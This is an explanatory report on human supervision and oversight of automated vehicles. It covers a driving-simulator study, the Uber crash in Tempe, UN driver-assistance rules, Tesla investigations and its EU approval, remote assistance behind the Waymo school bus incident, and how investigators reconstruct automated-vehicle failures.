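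The 24 participants, aged 23 to 36, wore virtual-reality headsets and overtook slower traffic on a two-lane road at a fixed 50 km/h. They could steer but not use the pedals. Each drove once manually and four times in each automated mode. On every automated drive, the car silently followed a path that would hit a motorcyclist unless the participant intervened.

Participants' reaction times were 1.33 standard deviations longer under traded control than under shared control. Their minimum time to collision was also somewhat shorter, and they needed more steering force. Part of the difference in reaction time could come from the measurement, since the researchers defined a reaction as conflicting steering force under shared control and as the transfer of authority under traded control. The conditions also favoured attention, because the researchers had warned participants about possible failures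 and a failure occurred on every drive.

Participants' sense of control was a poor guide to their performance. After accounting for the mode, those who reacted later reported more control. The researchers had expected the opposite, and suggest that late reactions need bigger corrections, which may feel more like being in charge. Participants also felt better understood by the automation when its steering conflicted less with theirs, though it followed a fixed path and did not adapt to them. A carmaker could therefore increase drivers' sense of control without giving them more control.

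Neither the number of takeovers nor the distance from the planned path predicted how responsible people felt. Some wrote that they felt less responsible under traded control because their hands were idle, and one felt less responsible under shared control because the wheel seemed to force certain moves. Suryana's doctoral thesis, which includes this experiment, concludes that responsibility cannot be inferred from behaviour alone. *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (Suryana, 2026) also proposes that operators keep feeling responsible only if they continuously perceive the situation as potentially hazardous. If that is right, keeping drivers feeling responsible conflicts with making driving more relaxing, which is how carmakers sell these systems.

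### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The modified Volvo was running a prototype ADS. Uber wanted the system to eventually drive unsupervised, but the test operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had the duties of a supervising driver.

The car was travelling at about 44 mph when its sensors first detected Herzberg. NTSB investigators reconstructed what the software did next.

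| Seconds before impact | Classification of Herzberg | Prediction or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
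| 1.5 | Other | Partly in the car's path; the software plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path, with no room to steer round; a one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The delay ends; the car starts to slow and sounds an alert |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded its record of where she had been. It therefore treated her as a new, stationary object and repeatedly failed to predict that she would keep crossing. It also could not classify her as a pedestrian, because its design did not allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

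Uber had added the one-second delay to prevent violent braking for false alarms. During the delay, the software checked the hazard and the operator could take over. If hard braking could no longer prevent a collision after the delay, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually rather than braking hard to reduce the impact. Vasquez took the wheel about 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. By a rough calculation, braking at 7 metres per second squared from the start of the delay would have cut that speed to below 20 mph. Uber disabled Volvo's own emergency braking whenever the test system was driving.

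The NTSB found that Vasquez had been visually distracted throughout the trip by her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked back at the road about a second before impact. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The car was over 100 metres from Herzberg when its sensors first detected her, roughly twice the distance it needed to stop, including 1.5 seconds for the operator to react.

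The NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against complacency, all of which it traced to a poor safety culture. Uber had stopped putting a second person in the car some months before the crash, and it rarely reviewed the footage from the cameras that filmed its operators. The other factors the NTSB listed were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

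Only Vasquez faced prosecution. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. Her case is a common example of a "moral crumple zone". The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses this term for a person who takes the blame for a system they only partly controlled.

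Uber's software was modular enough for investigators to read each classification afterwards, but during the drive the car did not show the operator that it was repeatedly reclassifying an object ahead. Its only alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, so even an attentive operator would have had to notice Herzberg independently and decide not to wait for the car to respond.

### What the UN rules ask of drivers

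UN Regulation No. 171 came into force in September 2024. Under its original text, the driver remains responsible for every manoeuvre, including those the system proposes. The system must let the driver override it at any time, and its actions must remain controllable given the driver's likely reaction time. It must check that the driver's hands are on the wheel, that their eyes are on the road, or both. If the driver ignores its warnings, it must bring the car to a stop.

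The rules depend on drivers to make up for the technology's limits. According to UNECE's text, a system might not fully comply with every country's traffic rules, and the driver's continued involvement compensates for this. The text also cautions that drivers are more likely to trust a better system and supervise it less. Improvements in the technology could therefore weaken the supervision on which approval depends.

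The original text let a driver command or confirm a manoeuvre, and left room for later rules on manoeuvres that the system starts by itself. A UN working party endorsed such rules in January 2026. According to *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a non-profit road safety campaign group, cars may overtake without the driver's confirmation, hands-off on motorways and hands-on elsewhere, while the system checks that the driver is looking ahead.

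ETSC objects that people are badly suited to watching a machine for long periods and then intervening in a split second. It points out that a driver whose eyes are on the road may be thinking about something else, but is still legally responsible for whatever the car does. It also wants an EU agency to investigate crashes, since Europe, unlike the US, does not require manufacturers to report them to a central regulator.

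Regulators and carmakers reply that these systems assist drivers rather than replace them. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, tested Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) for more than 18 months and concluded that using it correctly contributes positively to road safety. RDW also cites the system's strict, continuous driver monitoring, according to *How Dutch Regulators Proved Tesla FSD Was Safe Before European Approval* (2026), an account of RDW's explanation by the Tesla enthusiast site Tesla North. Tesla argues that it has repeatedly told drivers to be ready to intervene (Ott, 2026, *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*).

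Much depends on whether drivers use the system correctly. A system could improve safety for drivers who supervise it well and still lead many others to stop supervising. Yousif Al-Ani of Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, told WardsAuto that Tesla's US system can handle long periods of driving and create a false sense of security, making it hard for drivers to re-engage. RDW's case would be stronger if it published its evidence on how users behave. ETSC has asked it to do so, and to explain how the system determines that a driver's hands are available.

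### US investigations of Tesla

NHTSA has two large investigations into Tesla's supervised system. One, opened in October 2024 after a Tesla using the system struck and killed a pedestrian, concerns its use in fog, sun glare and other poor visibility. In March 2026 the agency upgraded it to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes. According to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, this step means NHTSA has found enough to suggest a real and significant problem. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* reports evidence that the system sometimes failed to detect poor visibility or did not warn drivers in time. In those cases, drivers had to notice without a timely warning that visibility was too poor for the cameras.

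The other investigation, opened in October 2025, covers 2.9 million vehicles and reports of cars running red lights or driving on the wrong side of the road. By December 2025 the agency had 62 complaints. Ott writes that many of the drivers in accidents told regulators their cars gave no warning before behaving erratically.

In October 2025, two Teslas stopped in live motorway lanes, one in Florida and one in Arizona, and other vehicles hit them, killing both drivers. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that Tesla's filings verified that driver assistance was engaged, but that the company redacted the crash narratives and software versions. The public filings do not show whether the cars stopped because their drivers had not responded to warnings or because the system made a mistake. In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three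 more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified three further deaths in crashes where one of Tesla's systems was reportedly engaged.

The fact that a driver-assistance system was engaged does not prove that it caused a crash. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* describes a Tesla that crashed into a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that the driver had overridden Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system, by pressing the accelerator all the way down. A driver's mistake does not always clear the manufacturer, though, as the 2025 Florida jury verdict in *Benavides v. Tesla* shows.

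### European approval

RDW gave Tesla's system provisional approval on 10 April 2026, using an EU exemption for technology that existing rules do not fully cover. SicurAUTO.it lists 11 other countries that have since recognised the approval, most recently Italy on 19 November. Drivers in the Netherlands may take their hands off the wheel as long as they can take over immediately, but drivers in Italy must keep their hands on the wheel.

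The Dutch authority requires monthly safety reports from Tesla instead of the usual annual ones. It said in June that nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million kilometres without any relevant incidents, according to TechCentral.ie's *Tesla's Christmas wish*. This suggests that serious failures are not frequent, but it is too little driving to show much about the risk of death. Dutch roads have roughly five deaths per billion vehicle-kilometres, so ordinary driving would average about 0.1 deaths over that distance, and a system several times as dangerous could easily have had none.

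The most concrete dispute has been over speeding. UN Regulation No. 171 prohibits settings that let drivers choose a default margin above the detected speed limit. Tesla's European system originally allowed a margin of up to 50%, so a driver could set it to travel at 45 km/h in a 30 km/h zone. In July, the Belgian road-safety group Johanna.be tested the system in Brussels, where it exceeded the limit on 16 of 29 stretches with a 30 km/h limit. SicurAUTO.it also reports that the system often displayed the wrong limit, so a driver relying on the screen might not have noticed the error.

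In November, Tesla renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe and cut the maximum speed margin to 10%, which resets to zero each time the car starts. A second update brought earlier attention warnings and required hands on the wheel above 130 km/h. UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring* reports that the system now counts a full violation if a driver is distracted during a manoeuvre, and that Tesla has relaxed its reminders to US drivers. ETSC still objects to the speed margin, arguing that 10% breaks the rule just as 50% did. This objection seems strong because the regulation's wording contains no exception for small margins.

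EU countries may vote on approval for the whole bloc on 15 December. Approval needs support from at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Tesla Mag calculates in *« Avec possibilité de vote »* (2026) that the 12 countries that already allow the system represent 28.6%, and they don't have to vote in favour. Germany's transport minister backs rapid approval (Stan, 2026, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software*). TechCentral.ie reports that France will not authorise the system as it stands, but Tesla Mag says that the French government has not announced a position. Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving* (2026) reports that the European Commission has confirmed that Tesla must make further safety changes before EU-wide approval. If the countries reject the system, the Netherlands must withdraw its approval within six months, and the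 national approvals based on it would end too.

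## Remote workers who advise driverless cars

A driverless car has nobody in the driver's seat to correct its mistakes, but the company that runs it employs people who can help from an office, sometimes in another country. They may check whether a passenger has left the car dirty, interpret a confusing scene for the car or, at one company, drive it slowly when it gets stuck.

### Four kinds of remote support

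In October 2026 the British government proposed four categories of remote support to the UN working group on automated driving, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs.

| Kind of support | What the remote person does | Who performs the driving task |
|---|---|---|
| Remote fleet management | Observes vehicles | The ADS |
| Remote assistance | Sends information or advice | The ADS |
| Remote driving | Steers, brakes or accelerates | The remote person |
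| Remote termination | Disables an automated feature until someone lifts the order | The ADS, until a moving vehicle reaches a mitigated risk condition |

One remote worker may help in several ways. The NTSB reports that after a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries, a remote worker in Michigan called the emergency services and later gave the car directions to the kerb.

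Assistance and driving are harder to separate in practice than in the table. Waymo has built a tool for moving a car that has stopped partly in a lane of a fast road. A remote worker could use it to prompt the car to move forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until the car is fully on the shoulder. Waymo says it has never used the tool outside training and has no remote drivers. But a worker using this tool would decide when the car moves and roughly where it goes, which is close to driving.

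Tesla openly allows remote driving as a last resort, so that staff can move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it. In a letter to Senator Edward Markey, who questioned seven companies in 2026, Tesla said a worker can take control only at 2 mph or less and can then drive at up to 10 mph. Elsewhere in the letter, Tesla gave a stricter condition, saying that direct control can begin only when the car is stationary.

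### How a request for help works

Most remote workers respond to requests from the ADS rather than watching a particular car for problems. The ADS sends a request when its software identifies a situation as ambiguous. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) gives an unusual road closure as an example for Aurora's driverless trucks. As an extra precaution, Waymo's cars also send requests in some cases where the ADS could confidently proceed.

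Waymo's system assigns each request to an available worker trained for that type of question. The information workers receive varies by company. Motional's staff see the view from the car's external cameras and sensors, along with a plan the ADS proposes. Zoox's staff can also hear what the car's microphones pick up. In their letters, none of the seven companies mentions telling workers how confident the ADS is or which part of the scene made it uncertain.

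The form of the question determines what the worker can contribute. At May Mobility, a worker can approve a manoeuvre outside the car's pre-approved behaviour or suggest another. Motional's workers can also approve a plan or propose a different one, such as two lane changes to get round a blocked pick-up area. Waymo's workers sometimes suggest paths too, but they also answer factual questions, and the ADS decides how to act on the answers.

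The ADS keeps driving or stays stopped while it waits for an answer. Waymo says that answers take seconds on average and that the ADS resolves the vast majority of questions before an answer arrives. The ADS is supposed to check any answer it receives against the current scene. In Waymo's example, a worker suggested a route, and the car delayed taking it because a cyclist was about to cross it.

Motional says that plans its remote workers have reviewed can become training data, so a worker's judgement in one car park could influence how the whole fleet drives after the next release. The company presents this as a way to reduce how much help its cars need. In 2022, about 90% of its remote interactions concerned unusual stationary obstacles, and now about 6% do. Motional doesn't give the total number of interactions, so these shares don't show how far the number of requests has fallen.

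### The school bus in Austin

The NTSB's preliminary report reconstructs the Austin incident of 12 January 2026 partly from video. At about 7:55 on a clear, dry morning, a westbound school bus stopped in the right-hand lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The empty Waymo was travelling east on the same undivided road and was the first vehicle to stop.

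Three cars then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it. The Waymo had sent its question about whether this was a school bus with active signals, and before an answer came, a fourth car overtook the Waymo on its right and passed the bus too. The worker in Novi, Michigan, then replied "No". The Waymo pulled away and passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, without a crash.

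The NTSB still lists the case as under investigation and has not determined a probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. Waymo had already recalled cars over school bus safety violations in December 2025, and NHTSA opened a query into that recall in November 2026, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

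### Why one wrong answer was enough

Waymo's prompt combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. "No" could mean that it was not a school bus, that it was a school bus with its signals off, or that the worker couldn't make out any signals. The last is a reason to keep waiting. The NTSB has not reported whether the worker could answer "unsure", or what the images showed.

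The prompt also did not mention the decision that depended on the worker's answer. A worker asked whether the car should stay stopped might have looked for children, or considered that another half a minute's wait would hardly matter for an empty car. Narrow questions are quick to answer and easy to audit, and they let the company say that the ADS makes the driving decision. But if the only reason to wait is that a school bus has its signals on, a worker who says the signals are off has in effect told the car to go.

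Four drivers had also passed the bus by the time the worker answered. Anyone watching could have taken that as a sign that the bus wasn't loading, but nobody outside the investigation knows whether this worker did.

It is harder to explain why the car, having stopped correctly, deferred to the worker's answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ADS puts the chance of active signals at 80%, and that workers asked whether the signals are on answer correctly 98% of the time. Out of 1,000 such scenes, the signals are on in 800, and workers wrongly answer "No" in 16 of them. The signals are off in the other 200, and workers correctly answer "No" in 196. After a "No", the chance that the signals are on is therefore 16 in 212, or about 7.5%. If the ADS's initial estimate had been 95%, that chance would be about 28%. Even a very reliable worker's answer can leave too much risk to justify driving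 past a bus that may be loading children.

The calculation also assumes that the worker's mistakes are independent of the car's uncertainty. If glare or a poor camera angle made the signals hard for the software to recognise, the worker may have had the same difficulty, and a "No" would then deserve less weight. Waymo has not published how its software weighs a worker's answer against its own estimate.

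All seven companies told Markey that their vehicles would not act on dangerous advice. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi would not follow guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". This claim is believable for physical hazards, because the sensors can detect a cyclist in a suggested path whatever the worker says. In Austin, the way ahead was presumably clear, and the danger was in misinterpreting the flashing lights. The ADS had requested help with interpreting them, so it had little basis for rejecting the worker's answer.

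A safer design would require more evidence to release a car than to hold it. One worker's "Yes" could be enough to keep the car waiting, while a "No" might need a second worker's agreement or a fresh check of the stop arms before the car moves. Some cars would then wait longer than necessary and delay traffic. For a stopped school bus, that seems a minor drawback, since the delay normally ends when the bus pulls away.

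### What seven companies told a senator

Senator Edward J. Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, wrote to the companies on 3 February 2026. The next day, Waymo's chief safety officer told a Senate hearing that some of its remote workers were in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Markey's office published the findings in March in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

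| Company | Where its remote workers are | One-way latency in milliseconds | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | Not disclosed | No |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140, worst case 500 | No |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 from the car, 80 to it | No |
| Nuro | United States | 200 | No |
| Tesla | Texas and California | Not disclosed | Up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | 150 in the US, 250 abroad | No, but has the unused 2 mph tool |
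| Zoox | United States | Worst case 333 | No |

None of the companies would disclose how often its workers help. May Mobility replied that such figures aren't comparable between companies and could mislead. Waymo argued that people can learn little about its ADS from the number of requests, because the software resolves most of them alone. That is a fair point about requests, but Markey had also asked what proportion of them led to human input that changed the car's plan. That figure would exclude requests the ADS resolved alone, and Waymo withheld it as a trade secret.

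Waymo's staffing limits how much help its cars can get. In *Advice, not control* (2026), Waymo reports that about 70 workers are on duty at any time, for 3,000 cars and more than 400,000 rides a week. That amounts to 11,760 hours of work a week, or at most about 106 seconds per ride. Workers spend some of that time waiting for requests and dealing with collisions, so the average ride gets less than that, and probably much less. This is too little time for people to be driving the cars remotely, although a few seconds of advice can still decide a manoeuvre, as in Austin.

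About half of Waymo's remote workers are in the Philippines. They need a Philippine driving licence but not a US one. Waymo trains them on the road rules of the places its cars serve and reserves the most complex tasks for US staff. Markey's office objects that a foreign licence is no substitute for passing a US test. Motional was the only other company with workers who lacked a US licence, because a few have a physical disability that prevents them from getting one.

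In a letter asking NHTSA to investigate the companies, Markey (2026) accepts that remote assistance is not inherently unsafe and may be an important safety backup. Waymo points to an independent audit in 2025 by the certification company TÜV SÜD, which found that its programme followed an industry guide to best practice. The audit examined training and daily operations, and checked that the work was assistance and not remote driving. Outsiders still can't calculate how often the advice is wrong, because none of the companies has published an error rate.

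### When a delay matters

Latency is the time a message takes to travel between the car and the worker. Waymo's figure for median latency at its overseas centres is 250 milliseconds. A car travelling at 35 mph (about 15.6 metres per second), the speed limit on East Oltorf Street, covers 3.9 metres in that time.

This delay would seriously handicap a remote driver. The screen would show the road as it was 3.9 metres earlier, and the car would travel another 3.9 metres before a command to brake arrived, if the delay was the same in both directions. With one second to react, the car would travel about 23.5 metres before it began to brake, compared with 15.6 metres for an equally quick driver on board. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a latency of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At Tesla's limit of 10 mph, a car would travel only 1.1 metres in 250 milliseconds,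 which is a good reason for the limit. Tesla did not disclose its actual latency.

While waiting for advice, a stationary car covers no distance, and a moving car's ADS can still brake for hazards. Waymo says its requests aren't designed to help avoid collisions in real time. If the connection fails, the companies' cars are supposed to stop somewhere safe by themselves. Markey's office replies that a car might need advice to get out of danger, when every fraction of a second would matter. This could happen if, for instance, a car stopped on a railway crossing, but even then the worker would probably take far longer to understand the scene than the message took to travel.

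Advice can be out of date by the time it arrives, however fast the network is, because the worker needs time to think. A cyclist riding at 5 metres per second moves 1.25 metres in 250 milliseconds but 25 metres in the five seconds that a worker might take to answer. The ADS therefore needs to check the scene again before it moves.

High latency seems unlikely to explain the mistake in Austin, though Markey's office asks whether it did. The worker was in Michigan, and Waymo's median latency for its US centres is 150 milliseconds. More importantly, the bus's stop arms were still out when the car drove past, so a slightly delayed image of the waiting bus should have led to the same answer as a current one.

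### Proposed rules

California has gone further than the US federal government. On 28 April 2026 its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted licensing, permit and training requirements for remote drivers and assistants, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Companies must also report more data, including how often their vehicles become immobilised.

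Such rules should exclude unqualified workers, but they might not have prevented the Austin incident. The worker was in the United States, probably on a fast connection, at a company that already trained and tested its staff. Regulators would also have to examine the wording of the software's questions, whether workers can say they are unsure, and what the car does after a wrong answer. SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Training and Human Factors* (2026), an industry guide, covers the training and assessment of remote assistants and the human factors that affect their performance.

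At the federal level, NHTSA is rewriting its 2017 voluntary guidance. It plans to publish drafts chapter by chapter, possibly including one on remote assistance and operational oversight, according to NHTSA's *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment*. The public can comment until 31 July 2027. The agency also began work in March 2026 on binding performance requirements for automated driving, but NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) lists no separate rule on remote assistance. In Congress, Senator Edward J. Markey has said he is working on legislation to impose "strict guardrails" on the use of remote operators, according to his office.

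The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles allows a remote intervention operator to do some of the tasks of an on-board operator, but not to drive. DGITM (2024), a directorate of the French transport ministry, quotes this rule.

The new UN rules are much vaguer. According to a proposal described in GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*, the text refers to remote functions 19 times but defines only remote termination. GlobalAutoRegs summarises proposed guidance under which "remote intervention" and "remote interaction" both mean that the ADS needs support for tactical functions while still performing the entire driving task. This is awkward, because tactical decisions such as whether to wait or go are part of the driving task. The definition makes sense only if the ADS assesses the advice before using it, and the Austin incident casts doubt on whether it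 does.

The guidance also will not explain how manufacturers should report cases in which a car needed remote interaction to get through a situation. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the working group accepted a proposal to mark that entry as not applicable, as a compromise to finish the document.

In its October paper, Britain suggests that countries first agree on the four categories and their definitions, without adding any requirements. They could then consider new rules on how an ADS must behave when expected remote support doesn't arrive. Such rules wouldn't cover the Austin case, in which the car received a prompt but wrong reply, so a separate rule on bad advice would be needed. The group that will take up the work holds its first official meeting in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026 and has until January 2029 to deliver its draft proposals.

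## Finding out why an automated vehicle went wrong

The remote worker's wrong answer helps to explain one school-bus violation in Austin. By mid-January 2026 the school district had counted 24 such violations that school year, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Waymo had by then blamed a dozen citations on a change to its software. An investigator needs records from inside the car to tell such causes apart, and most of these records belong to the company under investigation.

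### The records and who holds them

| Record | What it shows | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Camera, lidar and radar logs | What the sensors picked up | The company |
| Detected objects and predictions | What the software registered in the scene and where it expected others to go | The company |
| Planned paths | What the car was about to do, and when the plan changed | The company |
| Software version | Which release was driving | The company |
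| Remote-assistance records | The request, the worker's view, the answer and its timing | The company |
| UN-required recorder | Whether the ADS was in control, with some data and images from around an event | Stored in the vehicle, for authorised parties to retrieve |
| Outside video | What the car did and who was nearby | School districts, police, bystanders |

NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to Waymo about incidents involving school buses, shows how much a regulator can demand. For each incident, the agency requested the exact software version, video from at least 30 seconds before the violation to 30 seconds after it, and any video of remote assistance. It also requested a rendering that matched the video with the car's planned paths and its predictions for other road users. A company that fails to answer fully faces penalties of up to $27,874 per violation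 per day, with a cap of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

NHTSA also told Waymo to explain the decision-making behind each violation, and to add further views of perception or planning if the video did not make the behaviour clear. Waymo can supply these views because its system produces explicit objects and predictions. The maker of an end-to-end system that outputs only steering and acceleration would have none to supply. In either case, the company's own staff write the explanation and prepare any views.

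The new UN rules reduce this dependence a little by requiring a recorder in the vehicle, called a data storage system for automated driving. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's summary of the draft, lists standard data formats and protection against tampering, but the manufacturer still supplies the information needed to interpret the data. An amendment in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS: Correction to the DSSAD annex* (2026) requires images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it. That should cover most collisions, but it could miss the start of a long wait at a school bus, and a violation without a crash might not trigger the recording.

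The recorder's main purpose is to monitor safety and identify when the ADS was in control, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Review of the existing national / regional activities*. Its data can show who was driving but not why the car drove on. The rules are not yet in force. Under a United Nations notice (2026), countries have six months, until at least late January 2027, to object to Regulation No. 185. Sidley expects that the United States will almost certainly not adopt the parallel global regulation into its own law, so Waymo's cars in Austin may never have to carry the recorder.

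Video recorded from outside the car does not depend on the company. Every Austin school bus has several cameras. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, a contractor's staff filter the footage and the school district's police decide whether to issue a citation. The footage can prove a violation, but it shows only the outside of the car.

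### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and made the car pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

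The technical fault was fairly easy to find. Exponent, an engineering consultancy that examined the crash for Cruise, traced the dragging to the misclassification. A side camera had the woman's legs in view from the impact until the final stop, but the software detected them only briefly and did not track them. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that the cars would remain stopped after a similar collision. It estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have recurred every 10 million to 100 million miles. The range is wide because it is hard to estimate how often something happens from a single case.

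Regulators were uninformed for a different reason. More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials the next day, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate. Staff played the video at these meetings, in some cases over a poor internet connection, but did not point out the dragging. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also left it out. California's DMV learned of it from another agency and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise later paid a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine for filing a false report.

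The problem here was secrecy, which Cruise could have ended with one honest sentence. Honesty is not enough when a company hasn't found the cause of a failure, or has found only one of several causes, as may have happened with the school buses.

### Waymo's explanation

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo creates a release with a new way of predicting other road users, and deploys it widely in mid-September |
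| 22 September | First known violation from this cause; a Waymo passes a school bus in Atlanta on the same day |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs a fix in all affected cars |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 11 December – 14 January 2026 | Austin records at least five more violations |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens an inquiry into the fix |

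NHTSA's investigation began with a news report about an incident in Atlanta. A Waymo came out of a side street beside a stopped school bus, paused, then drove around the front of the bus and along its other side, close to children who were getting off. NHTSA had only this one report when it wrote *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), but it thought earlier cases were likely because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

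Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes its cars' illegal passing of school buses to the August release, which changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. The cars have a feature that keeps them from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. After the release, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as obstructing it, and the car moved off to clear the path, passing the bus.

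An engineer who reviewed only that feature would have found nothing new, because the change was in the predictions it received. Waymo does not say whether the new prediction method was a retrained network or rewritten code. Waymo filed the recall after the repair, so no car had to go back to a workshop. On 24 November, a week after the fix had reached every car, the head of NHTSA's defects office was still asking Waymo whether it had a fix and planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

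### Reconstructing a violation

Waymo has not published the tests behind its explanation, but engineers could check it. They would first load the software release the car was running, feed it the logged sensor data and see whether the simulated car again moves off while the school bus's stop arm is out.

The engineers would then replay the event with one factor changed. Counterfactual replay usually involves changing the scene, but here changing the software makes more sense. They could restore the older prediction method and leave everything else alone. If the car now waits, the new method made a difference. They could also keep the new method and switch off the feature for priority vehicles. If the car waits again, the violation depended on both the new method and the feature.

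The third step is to test the explanation in a way that it could fail. If Waymo is right, the log should show that the software classified the car as an obstruction shortly before it set off. If the log shows no such classification, the violation needs another explanation.

Finally, the engineers would search the fleet's logs for other cars that registered an obstruction and then moved past an extended stop arm. This search can find violations that no camera caught. The first event on Waymo's list drew no citation, and the company knew of it only from its own monitoring. But the search would miss violations with other causes, so a second search should cover every car that passed an extended stop arm, whatever its software had registered.

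### When a replay misleads

The simulated car may wait where the real one drove on. The log may hold compressed images, or begin too late to include something that still affected the car's plan. On the road, a busy processor may have worked from a slightly older image. The arithmetic can also differ, because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. In the usual number format, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, whereas adding 0.1 to the sum of 0.2 and 0.3 gives 0.6. Graphics processors do many additions in parallel and not always in the same order. The resulting tiny differences can change the decision when "wait" and "go" have almost equal scores.

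A single replay is therefore weak evidence. If the software would move off in 3% of runs from the same log, there is about a 74% chance (0.97¹⁰) that the car would wait in all ten of ten replays, and the engineers might wrongly clear the software. A thousand replays would produce about 30 violations.

A replay can mislead even when it matches the car's recorded movement. If compression has blurred the bus's flashing lights, the simulated car may pass the bus because it never detected them, whereas the real car detected them and moved off anyway. Engineers can catch this by also comparing the detected signals, predictions and planned paths at each moment, but an end-to-end system may provide few of these intermediate outputs.

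A change can prevent a violation without repairing its cause. Limiting a car's speed to zero, for example, would prevent it from passing a school bus. The incident of 12 January also shows that the same violation can have different causes. A replay of that incident has to include the remote worker's "No" at the right moment, and the car's predictions about the bus may not have contributed to the violation.

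### Repairing learned behaviour

Developers who want to change a learned behaviour can retrain the model, add a rule or restrict the service. Retraining on more examples of cars waiting at school buses might fix the fault in situations nobody thought to list. But the cars might also start waiting behind empty buses parked for the night.

An added rule is easier to read and test. Waymo's remedy seems closest to this, since the ADS no longer prioritizes moving out of the way over staying still for a school bus with its lights flashing or stop arm out. The rule still depends on detecting the lights or the arm. Waymo changed other behaviour around school buses in the same release, which may have made the cars safer but makes it harder to tell what effect each change had.

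Restricting the service can prevent violations even if nobody knows their cause. Austin's school district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo refused, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). The restriction would have suspended service for more than eight hours a day, but it would have prevented most of the later violations, including the one on 12 January.

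Waymo's trouble with freeway construction zones shows that a restriction can end too soon. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) recounts that the company stopped freeway rides in May 2026, recalled its cars in June and resumed the rides in July. Three of its cars later entered an active construction closure near Burlingame, California. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the November incidents followed an earlier restriction and corrective action. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways until the company demonstrates effective corrections.

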